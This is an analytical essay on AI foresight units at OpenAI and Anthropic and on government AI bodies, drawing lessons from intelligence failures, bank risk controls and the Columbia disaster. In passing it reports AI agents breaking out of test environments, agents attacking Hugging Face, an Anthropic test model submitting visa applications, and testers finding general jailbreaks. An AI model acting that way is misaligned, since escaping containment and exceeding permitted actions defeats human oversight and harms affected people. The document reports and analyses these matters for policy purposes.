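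Critics saw the closure as part of a turn from safety towards profitable products. Beecom's *Openai Exodus Continues Agi Readiness Advisor Miles Brundage Resigns* takes this view, but also quotes Brundage's hope to "publish freely" in a non-profit. His stated reasons better fit the narrower criticism that OpenAI was a poor place to do this kind of work in public. He gave his bluntest assessment in the post announcing his departure, where he said that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier developer was ready for AGI.

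In a similar case, at least two of OpenAI's economic researchers later quit over what they saw as pressure not to publish unwelcome findings, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*, which relays Wired's account from four sources. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote to colleagues that the team was drifting from research towards propaganda for its employer. Soon afterwards, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that OpenAI should "build solutions" and not just publish research on "hard subjects".

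On one reading, Kwon's memo makes a reasonable point, that a company should do more than write about the problems it causes. But a foresight unit often has to describe a problem before anyone has a solution. This matters for the current team because it reports to Kwon.

### Mission Alignment and the chief futurist

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the Mission Alignment team on 25 September 2024, a month before AGI Readiness closed. Beecom reports that some of AGI Readiness's projects were due to move there. The new team promoted OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The team did not do technical alignment research. Platformer broke the news of its closure in February 2026. OpenAI moved the team's seven members to other teams.

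OpenAI described the closure as a "routine reorganisation" in a fast-moving company. According to Tom's Hardware Italia's *OpenAI dismette il team sulla missione aziendale*, a spokesperson said the team had been a support function that helped employees and the public understand the mission, and that its work would continue across the company. The article described the closure as part of a pattern that began with Superalignment, and noted that OpenAI hadn't specified where the seven people had gone.

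If the spokesperson is right that the team mostly explained an existing mission, OpenAI lost less foresight capacity than the critics feared. But the assurance that "the work will continue across the company" is weak evidence that it will, because a company would say the same if it had assigned nobody in particular to do it.

Joshua Achiam, who had led the team, became OpenAI's chief futurist. His one named colleague was Jason Pruet, a physicist who had worked in the US national laboratories, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies. Achiam said in *Introducing Our Chief Futurist* that they would study how the world will change in response to AI and help people start addressing problems early. They planned to publish articles and research and to meet outside experts.

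One of their subjects was test-time compute, the computing power a model uses while answering. A model can often solve harder problems with more of it, so a rich government or company may get abilities from a released model that ordinary users never see. A release test run on a modest budget could also miss those abilities. Achiam was more interested in the effects on markets and rivalry between countries, but the subject would have been worth raising with a release team.

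The post's main public product was *AI and International Security* (2026), which Pruet and Achiam wrote with two colleagues. They interviewed senior national security leaders and examined how AI could affect military deterrence, the resources behind national power, and governments' ability to understand what is happening around them. The paper is dated 6 February, several days before Achiam's appointment became public, so they had done most of the work before the post existed.

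Achiam's last day was 24 July, less than six months after his February appointment. He said he had no particular reason for leaving, and OpenAI had not named a successor when 莊's *OpenAI再失一名元老！首席未來學家月底離職、服務逾9年、敢跟馬斯克拍桌* reported his departure. The Chinese business outlet Yicai interpreted the appointment as a move to a nominal job and claimed that he lost a power to review new products before launch. No other report supports that claim, and it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description of Mission Alignment as a support function. If he did have that power, Mission Alignment was more important than either OpenAI or most of its critics suggested.

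### Strategic Futures: the June mandate and the August essay

Dean Ball joined OpenAI on 6 July to start Strategic Futures, after working on AI policy in the Trump White House and then at a think tank. His team and the chief futurist overlapped for less than three weeks. The timing makes the team look like a replacement for the chief futurist, though neither man described it as one.

In June, Ball announced on Hyperdimensional that the team would shape the company's public and internal policy on frontier AI. It would work with technical staff, the Preparedness team, lawyers and senior executives. Ball argued that frontier developers will shape, and perhaps make, some of the most important decisions about governing AI. If he is right, a team that advises on the company's own rules could matter more than one that advises only on legislation.

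The team's blog opened on 20 August with a narrower focus. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) wrote that the team's one overarching question was how to restructure free society to preserve individual rights as transformative AI arrives. He called concentration of power the largest and most serious category of long-run risk.

He argues that a government needs soldiers and police to enforce its decisions, officials to run its bureaucracy, and workers whose taxes pay for both. If enough of these people refuse to cooperate, the government cannot function, which limits what it can do to them. Autonomous weapons could replace the soldiers, software could replace the officials, and taxes on data centres could replace taxes on wages. The government would then depend much less on its citizens' consent, even if it still held elections.

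Ball wants powerful people and institutions to check one another, as the framers of the US Constitution intended. He does not conclude that everyone should have unrestricted access to the most powerful AI, because a world in which any individual can easily harm millions is also badly balanced. He would limit compulsory collective action to a few serious risks.

| Subject announced in June | What became of it in the August essay |
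|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | A small category that requires narrow collective action |
| Recursive self-improvement | Not discussed by name |
| Effects on the labour market | Mainly a cause of people's lost bargaining power |
| Relations between developers, governments and society | The central subject |
| OpenAI's internal governance | No proposals |

Concentration of power suits a foresight unit because it is one of the slow harms that release tests miss. But the launch essay contains no indicators and no forecasts that anyone could score. Readers could derive some indicators from its argument, such as the share of government revenue that comes from taxes on wages. A launch essay doesn't have to lay out a work plan, and the team may be doing internal work that it can't publish.

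Ball writes that no one company or oligopoly should control the economy, but most of his argument concerns the state, and he doesn't address OpenAI itself. OpenAI owns some of the world's most capable AI, which makes it an obvious candidate to hold the kind of power he worries about. A good test of his team's independence would be whether it ever publishes an analysis of OpenAI as a possible source of that danger.

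### What Ball can say, and what he has said

Ball has more freedom to publish than most employees. OpenAI doesn't approve or edit what he writes on Hyperdimensional or on social media, and he made that a condition of taking the job. Posts on the team's blog include a note that the views are the author's own.

The exceptions are lawsuits, future product releases and other confidential plans. Such exceptions are normal for any company, but they cover most of what a foresight unit could usefully say about a coming release. The note that Ball's views are his own lets him disagree with his employer, but it also means that nobody can hold OpenAI to anything he writes.

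Ball used this freedom in an interview published on 6 September, Berruezo (2026), *Dean Ball (OpenAI): "We should not think about AI as a race"*. He described his team's job as envisioning the future as a distribution of outcomes and suggesting how to steer towards the better ones. He had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter in which employees of frontier developers asked governments to work out how they could slow AI development if they wanted to. He also floated slowing advances in AI's intelligence for six to twelve months while researchers worked on making models easier to monitor.

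A few days later he called for an end to the AI race. According to Exame (2026), he wrote on social media that human experts can no longer guarantee, or soon won't be able to, that frontier systems won't act dangerously and unpredictably. He saw no sense in envying a country that builds machines it can't control either, and wanted governments to cooperate on alignment, security and monitoring.

This statement is weak evidence that the team has influence, although it was striking from an OpenAI executive. Altman told employees that week that the company was open to slowing down, perhaps together with its rivals, so Ball was not contradicting the leadership. Ball had also criticised the race metaphor before he joined OpenAI, even though he had been the main staff author of a White House plan called *Winning the Race*. His views may have helped him get the job, in which case the statement reflects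 whom OpenAI chose to hire more than what his team has found.

In November, Ball (2026) described in *The Silent Consensus* a wave of flaws in basic internet software that frontier AI systems had recently found and defenders were hurrying to fix. He expected other dangerous capabilities to cause similar, overlapping emergencies, and much AI policy to take shape while these competed for attention. When he first gave the essay as a lecture, at Harvard, he said that much of frontier AI governance would be built "in a state of crisis", according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

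The "silent consensus" in Ball's title is the belief in the AI industry that machines will inevitably take over running companies and governments. Ball rejects it, partly because someone who had known today's AI capabilities five or ten years ago would probably have predicted far more unemployment than there is. That is useful evidence against confident predictions of rapid displacement, but it doesn't rule out displacement later. Ball admits he could be wrong if AI-run companies start to outcompete those run by people.

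His own team had already faced the problem of urgent work. The agents attacked Hugging Face in his first week at OpenAI. In *These Parchment Barriers*, his note to readers when the blog opened, he called his first six weeks "eventful" and apologised for not writing. He didn't explain what had kept him busy, but a foresight unit that ignored the worst incident in OpenAI's history would have looked useless to the rest of the company. Returning to longer-term work afterwards is the difficult part, and George Marshall's planners at the State Department often failed to do it.

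### Has Strategic Futures changed a decision?

When OpenAI hired Ball, Jason Kwon said the company would be better for having him "pressure-test and shape our thinking", according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*. OpenAI has since made several large decisions that a foresight unit might hope to influence, including pausing training twice and shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. Neither Ball's essays nor the press coverage of his team links the team to any of these decisions. The reasons Saachi Jain gave publicly for the GPT-6.1 decision came from tests of the finished model.

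The team was less than three months old when OpenAI shelved that model, and advice to executives is usually confidential, so the lack of public comment on its role doesn't show that it had no effect. But outsiders currently have no reason to credit the team with any release or training decision. Its influence might first appear in a rule about internal deployment or a safeguard that OpenAI starts unusually early, either of which would attract less attention than a cancelled launch.

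### The Anthropic Institute

Anthropic built its institute mostly from existing staff. The institute started with around 30 people, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*, and combines three research teams. The Frontier Red Team tests the limits of what Anthropic's models can do, including in hacking. Societal Impacts studies how people use AI, and Economic Research tracks AI's effects on jobs and the wider economy.

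This gives the institute direct evidence from current models, which a typical foresight unit lacks. If the red team finds that a new model is much better at hacking, the economists in the same unit could ask what happens to companies that can't patch their software quickly. But testers with rare skills may get pulled into each launch, turning the unit into another release team. Fewer than 30 people in the unit mainly think about the future, though Anthropic hasn't published a breakdown.

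When Anthropic announced the institute, the institute was still setting up work on forecasting AI progress and on how powerful AI will interact with the legal system. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, leads it as Head of Public Benefit. A separate Public Policy team handles Anthropic's lobbying and policy positions, whereas Strategic Futures handles both research and proposals for legislation. This separation should make it easier for the institute to publish a finding that undercuts Anthropic's lobbying in Washington, although the institute and the Public Policy team still work for the same chief executive.

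The agenda that Anthropic published in May contains more material for forecasts than Ball's launch essay does. The institute wants to measure the overall speed of AI research and use the results as an early warning of recursive self-improvement. A monthly survey would track how people see AI changing their work. The agenda also covers the lead-time problem, which is that AI capabilities can advance in months while regulators, insurers and infrastructure builders take years to respond. One of its research questions is whether automated software repair or defences prepared in advance could close this gap.

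Some of the questions, along with the proposed fire drill, concern who would have control in a crisis. One is about a hotline between companies and governments, like the one between Washington and Moscow in the Cold War. Another is where someone could intervene to slow an intelligence explosion, and whether governments or companies should have the power to do it. The institute has only posed these questions so far. Its most substantial answer to any part of the agenda is its June report, *When AI builds itself*.

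Anthropic says the institute "will shape the decisions Anthropic makes". For example, the company says it might share data it would otherwise keep private, such as its index of economic uses of AI, or release technology differently. As an example of releasing technology differently, it cites threat analyses that feed into Project Glasswing, its programme for using AI to secure important software.

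That is the closest either company's unit comes to a documented effect on a release, but the evidence is Anthropic's own description. The Frontier Red Team also existed before the institute, so its analyses might have had the same effect without the merger. Stronger evidence would be a decision that changed because the economists or forecasters noticed something the testers had missed. Zoë Hitzig, one of the institute's first hires, has the job of connecting its economic work to model training and development, so she may be well placed to bring about such a change.

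Anthropic also expects the institute's work to become an important input to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a part of the company's governance that helped develop the May agenda. The Trust already has some say over the company's risk reports, so a warning that Anthropic's executives disliked could reach people with some power to act on it.

Strategic Futures has no published link of this kind, because its formal route is through Kwon. But Anthropic only "expects" the Trust to use the institute's work. It hasn't promised that the Trust will see every warning or that anyone must reply. Anthropic also promises to report candidly what the institute learns, but it doesn't explain who decides what is too sensitive to publish. Ball's personal freedom is clearer, though the institute has more data to publish.

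### Other developers

It is unclear whether Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI has a comparable unit. The closest precedent at Google is DeepMind Ethics & Society, which DeepMind started in 2017 to study the real-world effects of AI with help from outside advisers. More recently, Shah and colleagues, who are technical safety researchers, did foresight work in a paper where they sorted future risks by whether anyone could prepare for them yet. Other companies may also do such work without giving it a name, so the lack of a well-known unit doesn't mean that nobody there does it.

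### Five units compared

| | AGI Readiness (OpenAI) | Mission Alignment (OpenAI) | Chief futurist (OpenAI) | Strategic Futures (OpenAI) | Anthropic Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Advise on the company's and the world's readiness for AGI | Promote and explain the company's mission | Study how AI will change the world | Shape frontier policy and internal governance | Study AI's effects, warn early, inform the company |
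| Size | Not public | 7 at closure | 2 | "Small" | About 30 at launch |
| Reporting line | Not public | Not public | Not public | Chief strategy officer | Led by a co-founder, with a planned role for the Trust |
| Freedom to publish | Limited, by its head's account | Mainly explained company positions | Articles and papers under OpenAI's name | Personal views, except on confidential matters | Company publications, approval process not public |
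| Known influence on releases or training | None public | None confirmed | None public | None public | Project Glasswing, by the company's account |
| Lifespan | Closed October 2024 | About 16 months | Under 6 months | Since July 2026 | Since March 2026 |

OpenAI closed two of its units when their heads left, and the third when it gave that unit's head a new title. The units seem to have depended heavily on individuals, much as the Policy Planning Staff's influence depended on its director. That is compatible with OpenAI's view that these were ordinary reorganisations, since a company that changes this quickly reorganises product teams too. The critics' view would be stronger if OpenAI's leaders had closed a unit after rejecting its advice, but no public record shows that.

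Frequent reorganisation still particularly damages foresight, whatever the motive, because forecasts can take years to check. If OpenAI's AGI Readiness team had made a two-year forecast just before it closed, the forecast would have come due in October 2026. By then OpenAI had closed Mission Alignment, appointed and lost a chief futurist, and started Strategic Futures, which has never said that it checks its predecessors' forecasts.

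## What foresight bodies have governments built for AI?

The US government's newest body for thinking about advanced AI is a temporary task force, planned to last 120 days, in which senior officials with other jobs answer a set of questions by a deadline. Britain and the United States also have technical institutes whose researchers test models. Some governments keep a standing foresight office, which studies long-term change in any field and rarely has an AI model to examine.

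All of these government bodies depend on developers for knowledge of unreleased models, so what developers have to tell them, and how early, limits what they can foresee.

### The Super Intelligence Force

President Donald Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, the week after AI executives signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. "Super intelligence" is his preferred term for any AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the force, which reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The vice-chairs are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members.

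Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force adopted its charter at its first meeting on 15 October, which started the 120-day period for producing its report. The report is therefore due by about 12 February 2027. By early December the White House had issued accounts of several meetings, but the task force had published no report.

It has asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology to evaluate risks in cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the council, will lead a risk study, Clayton said in an interview summarised in CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*.

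Few planning units have had such good access to a president, but the charter settles some of the largest questions before the study begins. According to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, officials told the *Wall Street Journal* that the force would leave industry mainly responsible for managing AI risk. Under the charter, the force will also study how to improve the federal response under existing legal powers. Clayton argues that "the risk of not being first is high", because leading the field will help America deal with the other dangers.

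He may be right about foreign rivals. But a foresight unit should test that claim against several scenarios, including one in which the danger comes from the leading American model, and it can't do that in a report that takes the claim for granted.

The charter leaves other questions open. Hindustan Times reports that the force's report must cover civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from excessive regulation, and that the force may examine whether the law should require developers to notify the government of security breaches. Trump has resisted new AI regulation, so if the force recommended such a law, that would be good evidence that it can reach conclusions he dislikes.

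Democrats have criticised the force since Trump announced it. Senator Mark Warner welcomed Clayton's appointment but said nobody knew what authority he would have, or whether it would include reviewing the most advanced models, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*. Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether the force would produce real protections or only publicity. Representative Lori Trahan said the force lacked a lasting strategy authorised by Congress.

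They were speaking around the time of an election campaign, but Trahan's objection is sound whatever her motives, because a president can close a body that he created by announcement. The charter allows, but does not guarantee, an extension or a transfer of the work to an agency.

### Early warnings and prosecutors

The task force also wants more information from developers. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, is designing a system of "early warnings and systemized notifications" about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). In 2026, AI companies often disclosed their agents' breakouts weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers found them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

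The force's leaders have told companies that delayed notification "will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The consequences for a company that delayed are less clear. No new laws or rules were discussed at the first meeting, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Clayton says the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with wrongdoing.

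These early warnings mostly concern things that have already gone wrong. A complete record would still be valuable for forecasting. If developers reported 20 agents leaving their test environments in one quarter and 60 in the next, from about the same number of tests, the government would have an indicator that no single company could compile. But incident reports would not cover a planned training run or a safeguard that is behind schedule.

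Companies may also hesitate to report candidly to a body with close links to prosecutors. One of the force's three committees handles law enforcement. In November the Justice Department announced its own task force, which coordinates the department's AI cases and is its main contact with Clayton's group, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). American aviation separates reporting from enforcement. Few pilots would volunteer a mistake to the agency that can take away their licence, so since 1976 they have been able to report near-misses to NASA, which removes their names.

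In November the force discussed how banks, energy companies and other operators of critical infrastructure could report attacks without fear of legal consequences. CNA mentions no similar protection for AI developers. The 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about digital threats was also due to expire in December.

Urgent business has already taken up some of the 120 days. Stan says the force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that submitted visa applications. In December the force's members repeated a government assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

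At the same meeting the force and the companies set dates for carrying out the accord:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for checking that models don't access systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place, and aim for an independent board committee to review compliance |

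The companies are therefore due to settle their minimum standards about 12 days before the force must report on the risks. Companies shouldn't wait for a report before hiring an auditor, but if the force finds a risk the standards missed, it will have to persuade the companies to reopen them.

### The Pentagon's steering committee

Congress gave the Pentagon a task closer to pure foresight in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025. Section 1535 told the Secretary of Defense to establish an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026, led by the deputy secretary and the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must study how AI more advanced than today's, including AGI, might develop and track rivals' progress towards it. It must also propose how the department should adopt and oversee such systems. Its report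 to Congress is due by 31 January 2027, and the committee expires at the end of that year.

It is unclear whether the Pentagon met Congress's statutory deadline in April or how much the committee has done since. The January report will provide better evidence if enough of it is public.

The mandate revives some of the work of the Office of Net Assessment, which Hegseth had ordered closed nine months before the act became law. But the committee's senior members run the armed forces, so much will depend on whether they have staff who can work on the subject full time. As a large customer, the Pentagon can use its contracts to request information about future models, though a supplier has reason to describe its next product favourably.

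### The British and American institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute started in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and is part of the government's science and technology department. It has no legal right to see unreleased models, so it relies on agreements with developers. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. They checked the models' abilities in biology, hacking and software, then gave the developers their findings. This work closely resembles a release team's, except that the testers are outside the company.

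The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, pools results from more than 30 models that the institute tested over two years. In those tests, the length of hacking tasks that models could complete without help was doubling about every eight months. That figure is now a year old, and METR's estimated doubling times for similar trends have shortened, so it is not a sound basis for scheduling safeguards today.

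The report also measured progress in safeguards. The institute's experts found a general way past the protections of every system they tested. But for one kind of biological misuse, the time they needed rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. A foresight unit needs such evidence as much as capability trends, because it shows how much a determined developer can improve a safeguard in half a year. One company would find it hard to collect, since rivals don't normally let each other test unreleased models.

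The institute also funds research on controlling future systems and hosts the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report. Its staff can therefore connect test results with longer-term questions, if work on the next launch doesn't take up all their time.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, also began as an AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major models before and after release. Some of its best-known public work compares American models with downloadable Chinese ones, such as DeepSeek's. These reports resemble net assessments and help officials track the gap between the countries, but they contain little about what either country's models will do in two years.

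In June 2026 Trump gave part of the testing to the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency. Under a voluntary framework, the NSA will use a secret benchmark to decide which new models count as frontier models, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. Developers may also ask whether an unfinished model is likely to qualify, which could alert the government to a powerful model before it is ready to test. However, developers can choose not to ask, and outside forecasters will find it hard to learn from a secret benchmark.

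The European Union and California rely less on voluntary cooperation. The EU's AI Office can require information about general-purpose models on the European market and demand access to evaluate them. California receives the summaries of internal risk that SB 53 requires. These powers exist mainly to enforce rules, but a foresight unit could also use the information if the law allowed enforcement staff to share it.

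### Singapore, Finland and the OECD

Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures, set up in 2009, is part of the Prime Minister's Office. It builds on scenario planning that began in the country's defence ministry in the 1980s. The centre develops national scenarios, trains officials and publishes essays and cards about forces that may change Singapore, including AI, ageing and climate change. This breadth helps planners see how AI might affect a shrinking workforce, but it leaves less time to study frontier models in detail. The centre gives most of its advice to officials in private, so outsiders can rarely trace a decision back to it.

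Finland conducts foresight publicly through its parliament, which created the Committee for the Future in 1993 and made it permanent in 2000. The committee's 17 members prepare parliament's reply to a report on the future that each government must submit, and they commission studies of new technologies. At a hearing in 2021, the committee questioned a system based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The exercise was partly a stunt, since the answers were no guide to policy, but it let legislators try the technology more than a year before ChatGPT made it famous.

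The committee seldom handles bills, so it would influence AI law mainly through what its members learn and later argue elsewhere in parliament. This influence is real but very hard to document.

The OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures gives governments non-binding advice. In a November 2024 report, *Assessing Potential Future Artificial Intelligence Risks, Benefits and Policy Imperatives*, the group narrowed a long list to ten benefits, ten risks and ten policy priorities. The risks included concentration of power and races between developers that lead them to neglect safety. The list was sensible, but the group gave no probabilities and did not say which safeguard governments should start first.

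The OECD's foresight work has reached other policy advisers. Its four scenarios for 2030 appear in the second International AI Safety Report, though that does not mean they have changed policy. The OECD also runs a voluntary scheme in which developers publish answers to questions about how they manage risk. Because these answers are public, they give the OECD no advance view of an unreleased model.

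| Body | What it can learn from developers | Whom it advises |
|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Force | Incident reports, through a system still in design | The president and his chief of staff |
| Pentagon steering committee | Whatever contracts and cooperation provide | The Secretary of Defense and Congress |
| UK AI Security Institute | Test access to some models before release, by agreement | British ministers and the developers |
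| CAISI | Test access before release, by agreement | The Commerce Department and other agencies |
| Centre for Strategic Futures | Mostly public information | Singapore's ministers and senior officials |
| Committee for the Future | Public information and hearings | Finland's parliament |
| OECD expert group | Public information and its members' expertise | Member governments |

### Governments compared with developers

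A government can prepare for harms that no developer could prevent alone. If AI models help criminals find software flaws faster, a developer can restrict its own model, but a government can also require power companies to patch their software sooner. It can stockpile medicines, retrain workers or change the law. It also has a better claim than a developer to decide who should bear a risk, because voters can remove it. The Super Intelligence Force plans to consult civil liberties and consumer groups, whose members may never have used a frontier model.

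However, governments usually learn about new capabilities later than developers do. Even an institute with early access typically tests a model after the developer has spent months training it. The force began nearly three months after the attack on Hugging Face.

Governments also struggle to hire specialists, because AI companies can pay far more and recruit faster. The White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the federal personnel office 60 days to expand a program for hiring cybersecurity specialists. The program may bring in people who can repair software, but forecasting what the next model will do requires different skills.

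Elections also affect what happens to a body's advice. Democrats won control of Congress in November, and in *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), Engadget expects them to investigate the technology companies' dealings with Trump. The task force will deliver its report to Trump, but any new law it recommends would have to pass a Congress led by its critics. They could ignore the recommendation or require incident reports in a bill of their own. An earlier change of control in Congress ended the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995.

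Companies don't face elections, but private ownership has not made their foresight units more durable. OpenAI closed or lost three in less than two years, while Finland's parliamentary committee has lasted 33 years under governments of the left and right. A developer could more easily make a unit permanent than give it the committee's legitimacy. The unit would still need access to the company's models, because that access is a developer's main advantage over Finland's parliament.

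## Where should a foresight unit sit, and what powers should it have?

Access to unreleased models helps a unit see dangers, but many famous warnings failed even though somebody had seen the danger. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts examined surprise attacks and other intelligence failures, and concluded that the leaders who received intelligence made the crucial mistakes more often than the people who collected or analyzed it. Evidence about an enemy's plans is usually ambiguous, and busy leaders tend to interpret it to fit their existing policy.

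Betts doubted that reorganisation would help much, because each remedy creates its own problems. When an agency appoints a devil's advocate to argue against the prevailing view, colleagues soon learn to hear the arguments out and then carry on as before. A more sensitive warning system misses fewer attacks but raises more false alarms, so people learn to discount it. In spring 1973, for example, Israel mobilised reserves against an expected Egyptian attack that didn't come. Egypt massed troops again that autumn, and Israeli leaders, partly because they remembered the false alarm, didn't order full mobilisation until hours before the attack on 6 October.

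Christoph Meyer and colleagues give the person who warns a larger share of the responsibility. *Recasting the Warning–Response Problem* (2010) treats a warning as an attempt to persuade a recipient, who has to notice it, accept it, rank it above other business and decide to act. *Warning about War* (2020), by Meyer, Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto, examines warnings before the conflicts in Rwanda, Darfur, Georgia and Ukraine, and disputes the habit of blaming leaders' lack of will. Trust between the person warning and the recipient mattered, for instance. All four conflicts happened, so the cases can't show how often leaders rightly ignored an equally persuasive warning.

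### The cost of false alarms

A well-judged warning will usually look like a false alarm afterwards. Suppose a pause costs a developer $20 million and would prevent an incident that costs $1 billion. The pause is worth it if the chance of the incident is above 2%. If the foresight unit correctly puts the chance at 5%, leaders should pause, even though 19 times out of 20 the incident would not have happened even without the pause.

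Pausing for 20 such warnings would cost $400 million and prevent an expected $1 billion of harm. But there is a 36% chance that none of the 20 incidents would have occurred, in which case the company would have spent the money and prevented nothing. An executive who judges the unit by its last few warnings would close it. The unit therefore has to state probabilities and costs in advance, and leaders have to agree how many false alarms they will tolerate.

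### Close to leaders or independent of them?

Meyer's work supports putting the unit close to the people it advises, since they are more likely to believe someone they know. The argument for distance is that a planner who is friendly with the chief executive may stop writing things the chief executive dislikes. A study of banks suggests that a company can combine some closeness with some distance.

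In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli used company filings to build an index of risk management at more than 70 large US bank holding companies. The index covered whether each firm had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was a senior executive, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. It also covered how often the board's risk committee met and whether its independent directors had banking experience.

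Companies with higher scores before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it, and their shares lost less on the worst trading days. Between 1995 and 2010, companies with high scores in one year also tended to have smaller extreme losses the next year.

The firms chose their own arrangements, so a cautious board might both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid risky mortgages. Ellul and Yerramilli compared each company with itself over time, which controls for fixed differences between companies but not for a board becoming more cautious. The index also combines rank, pay and board oversight, so it can't show which of them helped. The losses fell on the banks' own shareholders, who had good reason to want a warning. The study is still better evidence than a planner's memoirs, and it supports giving the head of a foresight unit both senior rank and direct access to directors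 who understand the subject.

### Advice, a written answer or a veto?

The case for a veto is strongest where a deadline has distorted an organisation's judgement. On 1 February 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke up, killing its crew of seven, after foam from the fuel tank had struck its left wing during launch. In its 2003 report, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board judged NASA's organisation to be as much a cause of the accident as the foam.

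NASA had committed to a launch on 19 February 2004 that would complete the core of the International Space Station, and managers received a screensaver that counted down to that date. Foam had come off during a launch in October 2002, but NASA kept flying before the investigation was finished. During Columbia's last flight, engineers tried three times to get images of the wing, but managers did not pursue their requests. The engineers found they had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, although NASA normally required proof that it was safe.

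The board recommended an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements. Only this authority could waive them. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

An AI developer could give the same power to whoever checks models against its safety framework. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, said in Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* that without "hard constraints", a company in a race can easily convince itself to cut tests short.

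A veto suits a foresight unit less well, because the unit often has only a 5% probability and a trend to go on, while the technical authority would have had a written requirement and a physical shuttle to inspect. If the unit could block a project on such evidence, managers would have good reason to withhold information from it, and its own staff might skew their estimates to avoid a fight.

Pure advice has the opposite weakness, because nobody has to reply. The US National Transportation Safety Board has powers somewhere in between. It investigates accidents and can't order changes, but when it sends a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, the law requires a written reply within 90 days that either gives a timetable for adopting it or explains the refusal. By the board's count, recipients have adopted roughly four in five of its recommendations, though some would have done so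 without the rule. A foresight unit should expect a lower figure, because a forecast is less persuasive than a recent crash.

A 2006 NASA launch decision shows how an official can reject safety advice on the record. NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both advised against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam could still come off the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them and explained publicly that he accepted the risk, partly because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The flight's success doesn't prove he was right, but the public could see who had made the decision and why.

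### Chief executive, board or outside body?

In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023), Jonas Schuett of GovAI takes a model of accountability that banks and other large firms already use and applies it to AI developers. The first line is the researchers and managers who build and deploy models, and who are responsible for the risks they create. The second line is specialists in risk, law or ethics who advise the first line and challenge its decisions. The third line is internal auditors, who check the work of both and report to the board, independently of management.

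A foresight unit belongs in the second line because it challenges plans rather than carrying them out. If it also ran the safeguards it had recommended, it would have to judge its own work. Release teams often do both first-line and second-line work, since the same people may build a filter and then assess whether it is good enough.

Schuett acknowledges that there is little evidence that the model reduces harm. A British parliamentary commission went further in 2013, concluding that the three lines had given banks a false sense of security and that risk and audit staff had lacked the status to challenge the people who brought in the money. That fits Ellul and Yerramilli's results, and it means that giving a unit a formal position in the organisation achieves little unless the unit also has rank.

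A foresight unit has good reason to report to the chief executive, who knows the company's plans and can act on a warning immediately. If the warning is about the chief executive's own plan, the unit could take it to the board instead, though directors meet only a few times a year and depend on management for most of what they know. In 2024, OpenAI turned its Safety and Security Committee into an independent board committee that could delay releases, according to Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*.

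An outside body, such as a regulator or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, has less to lose from a delayed product than an internal unit does, but it usually learns of the plan later. The sensible compromise is for the unit to report to the chief executive on daily work, and for independent directors to appoint its head and approve any dismissal.

### Secret or published work?

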